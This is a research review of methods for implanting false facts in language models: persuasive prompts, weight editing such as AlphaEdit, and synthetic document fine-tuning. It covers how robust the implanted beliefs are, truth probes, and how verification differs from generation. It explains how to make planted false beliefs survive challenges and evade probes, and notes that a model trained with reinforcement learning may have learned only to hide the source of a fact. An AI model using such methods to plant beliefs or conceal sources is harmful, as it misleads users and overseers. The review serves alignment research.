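The team tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. In the simplest method, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the team kept the one that worked best. They also tried AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights much as ROME does.

Their third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model then writes news articles, textbook chapters and other documents set in that world. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts to stop the model from bringing up the fact when it was irrelevant.

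One of the implanted facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether a model used it, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually answered such requests in line with the implanted facts, but directly edited models mostly didn't.

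Prompting and training on documents had different effects when the researchers challenged the models. They told each model that it had been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on documents mostly kept to it and argued back. Letting a document-trained Qwen3-32B think for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference.

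How well the documents worked depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Survived challenges? | Could a strict probe tell it from true facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | mostly | no |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | mostly | in two of five cases |
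| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | mostly | yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | often not | yes |

The success with recent events is less impressive than it looks, because the original model already found many of the false versions plausible. The blatant errors produced the strangest behaviour. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. This behaviour fits the argument of *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. The essay argues that the main problem is how to measure these tendencies.

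In both prompted and document-trained models, an ordinary truth probe classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, so it couldn't distinguish claims a model would soon abandon from claims it would defend. For the stricter test in the table, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to separate true from false across subjects. Including implanted true facts made it harder for a probe to succeed just by detecting synthetic training text. But the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was, so it may have detected oddness rather than disbelief.

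A model can also hold a fact without applying it. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes models that recalled implanted facts when asked but ignored them during tasks. Writing training documents closer to the task helped. For example, a model reworking TypeScript code might apply a statement about TypeScript code but not a general one about what European regulators prefer.

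### Edits that change only the answer

Standard scores may overstate how well direct editing works. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests three recent editing methods on Llama 3 8B. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model wrote the new answer to 78 percent of the questions, up from 18 percent. The team then showed the edited models the old and new answers together and asked them to choose from memory. The models chose the new answer much less often than the standard scores would suggest. In one case, a model wrote "DC Universe", as the edit required, but chose its original answer, "New Gods", when shown both.

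Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance and conclude that the edits did not really change the model's memory. But choosing from a list and writing an answer are different tasks. If a fact depends on different weights in each, an edit could change the model's memory of it in one task but not the other.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) has more direct evidence that the old fact remains in the edited model. A sparse mask was trained on a small set of edits to interfere with a small part of the model, and it also restored the original answers for edited facts outside that set.

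Edited facts are also more likely than pretrained ones to disappear during later fine-tuning. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests this is because an edit usually changes a few layers and relies on one wording, while pretraining spreads a fact over more layers and many wordings. If so, richer training text should help. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that introducing new facts through stories improved results for every dataset and method tested.

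### A model that accepts facts from its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with a tag stating the relevant fact before each document. They tested the model by putting new false facts in the tag and counting how often it acted on them without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the model did this 9 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

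The model was still easier to talk out of a fact than models trained on documents about that particular fact. Reinforcement learning raised the rate further by rewarding the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. But this reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief, so, as Sutradhar and Roger warn, the model may only have learned not to mention its source.

They therefore looked at the activations too, using a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle layers into words. When the original model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than usual. In the trained model, these words were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. This is consistent with the trained model believing the false facts, but a model that had learned to follow the tag without checking the fact might give the same result.

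### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Confirming a fact and producing it from memory are different abilities. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked both during training. They invented 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 models on ten wordings of each fact, using two sizes from each family, ranging from 3 to 14 billion weights. The training text contained only statements, so it included none of the test questions.

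The generation score is the probability that the model gives the right answer to an open question. For verification, the model has to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Let A be the share of right answers it accepts, R the share of wrong answers it rejects and α the share of users' suggestions that are wrong. The verification score is

$$V = (1-\alpha)A + \alpha R \qquad V' = V - \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$$

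V′ is V minus the score a model would get by always giving the more common verdict. Suppose a model accepts 80 percent of right answers and rejects 88 percent of wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, V is 0.84 and V′ is 0.34. If only a tenth are wrong, V is 0.81 and V′ is −0.09, which means the model does worse than if it accepted every answer.

All eight models got better at verifying facts before they got better at generating them. For a while, a model could confirm facts that it almost never produced, and the smaller Phi-4 model never fully closed this gap. The gap did not show in the training loss, which fell steadily throughout.

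One reason may be that verification requires less information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the probability of "Hoibalbali" from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model will still hardly ever write the name, but a yes-or-no answer could draw on the thousandfold increase. The question also contains both names, so the model doesn't have to recall one from the other.

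The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off, remaining higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts. The scores exaggerate this difference slightly, because guessing gives 50 percent on verification and close to zero on generation.

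Finally, Davidson and colleagues trained models that had already learned the original facts on the same sentences with new answers. The models began to write the new answers and almost stopped writing the old ones. But when asked about each answer separately, they confirmed both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Outside researchers can't control what commercial models train on, so Davidson and colleagues used real events that get different amounts of coverage on the web. They asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families about closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024.

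For the least-covered events, the models could neither give nor verify the answer. With more coverage they could verify it but often couldn't give it, and with the most coverage they could do both. They could do both for share prices from earlier years than for basketball scores, and never fully managed it for lottery numbers. The three subjects may differ partly because a closing price is one number, a basketball score is two and a lottery draw is six. But this can't explain why models did better on recent events within the same subject.

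For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80 percent of right scores and rejected 88 percent of wrong ones, the rates in the example above. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, Alice is right, and each asks the model to check their own version. If the two verdicts are independent, these are the chances of each outcome:

| | Model accepts Bob's score | Model rejects Bob's score |
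|---|---|---|
| **Model accepts Alice's score** | 9.6% | 70.4% |
| **Model rejects Alice's score** | 2.4% | 17.6% |

Asking a second model would not always reveal an error. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right about more than 90 percent of the share prices, but they were both wrong more than twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. More reasoning effort barely improved accuracy. Smaller models trained to imitate larger ones had a wider gap between verification and generation.

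A fourth test used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American song chart, to look for double confirmation after real changes. The researchers named a wrong song and asked models whether it had held a certain rank in a given week. Models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held that rank a week earlier or later. The effect faded as the gap approached five weeks. Gemini showed it about equally for earlier and later weeks, while GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept songs from earlier weeks.

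### What should a new fact change?

It is hard to judge whether a model has updated its beliefs correctly without a standard for correct updates. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that research on editing lacks one. Even after a simple edit, it can be unclear what else the model should believe. If it learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian or that both come from somewhere else. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source or context to indicate how the model should interpret it.

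They propose probability theory as the standard and test it in a simplified world where the right answer can be calculated. In that world, a person's education affects their likely occupation:

$$P(\text{job}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\,P(\text{school})$$

Suppose 70 percent of an architecture school's graduates become architects, compared with 5 percent of a law school's. If we are 95 percent sure that Arthur Green attended the architecture school, and the only alternative is the law school, the chance that he is an architect is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 67 percent. If new evidence makes us 95 percent sure that he attended the law school, the chance falls to about 8 percent. Our beliefs about where he was born and which schools other people attended should not change.

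Hase and colleagues trained a small model with 83 million weights on 204 million tokens of text about such a world, then edited single facts. The model always gave the new answer to the edited question, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when the edit should also have changed a related fact about the same person, the model gave the right answer only 1 percent of the time. For example, after the researchers changed Grace Stone Coates's school, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make this inference.

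Hase and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may do better, but they see reason to doubt it because models learn from fixed collections of text, and nothing in this training requires them to revise beliefs as the world changes. One piece of evidence against this doubt is that, during fine-tuning, models sometimes rely more on text that has proved useful for predicting later text.

*What happens when you train models on false facts*, a small probe study posted on the forum LessWrong, found a similar trade-off after synthetic document fine-tuning. A model with 3 billion weights changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion weights mostly left those alone but changed the related ones less reliably.

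The standard also depends on why the fact is new. *ThinkEval* (2025) counts a fact as deeply edited up to n steps if nobody can deduce the old version from the model's remaining knowledge within n steps of reasoning. This makes sense if the old fact was a mistake. But if Varnholt has replaced a previous mayor, the model should still be able to name that mayor and describe what they did in office.

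### Why would a model confirm both answers?

Suppose a model first learns that Tomas Ferrick is the mayor of Lisbon, then that Ilse Varnholt is, and afterwards confirms both. It might hold two contradictory beliefs, or it might have recorded Ferrick as mayor at an earlier date than Varnholt. It might also just tend to say yes. Davidson and colleagues offer an explanation close to a fourth possibility, that the model still recognises Ferrick's name because the new text never said he had left office.

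In some cases there may be no contradiction. A disease can have two cures, and one of the training sentences calls Hoibalbali "a cure". A clear test needs facts with only one right answer at a time, such as who holds an office.

After training, the models almost never gave the old answer, which is evidence against their holding the old and new beliefs equally strongly. But the way a model produces an answer could explain why generation changes and verification doesn't. Suppose "Ferrick" has a score of 5 and training raises the score of "Varnholt" to 8. Softmax makes all the options compete, so "Varnholt" becomes about 20 times as likely as "Ferrick". Two separate yes-or-no questions involve no such competition, so a model that says yes whenever a score is above 4 will confirm both names.

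Models keep some trace of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts, one after another. Probes distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with about 90 percent accuracy. After 30 more passes through all the sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With extra training, the model itself could correctly output which stage a name came from about 80 percent of the time. This shows that the information is available, but not that models use it to decide what is true now. Models also don't always read facts in the order in which they were true.

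The tests by Davidson and colleagues don't fully rule out a general habit of saying yes. The researchers asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so a model couldn't succeed by always replying "True". They also checked that models didn't start claiming that Hoibalbali cures malaria. But malaria is a familiar disease with known treatments, so a model could pass this check and still accept any invented drug for an invented disease, much as Gemma accepted both Volvo and BMW as the maker of the B58.

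An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching a model about the mayors of many cities and then replacing each one. For half of the cities, the new text would say that the old mayor had left office. For the other half, it would mention the old mayor equally often without saying so. The researchers would then ask about Ferrick, about Varnholt and about the mayor of another city, whose name is just as familiar. They would also give the model tasks such as drafting an invitation to the mayor. For the cities where the text never mentions a departure, the explanations predict different results:

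| Explanation | Accepts another city's mayor as mayor of Lisbon | Accepts Ferrick as mayor today | Invites Ferrick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of saying yes | yes | yes | no |
| Record of two dates | no | no | no |
| Two beliefs | no | yes | sometimes |
| Recognition that nothing has corrected | no | yes | no |

If the model stopped accepting Ferrick only when the text said he had left, the missing correction would be the cause. A model that had stored two dates should also say that Ferrick was mayor before Varnholt. Davidson and colleagues have published their code, and their main experiments took only about 1,000 hours of processor time, so a test of this kind would be feasible.
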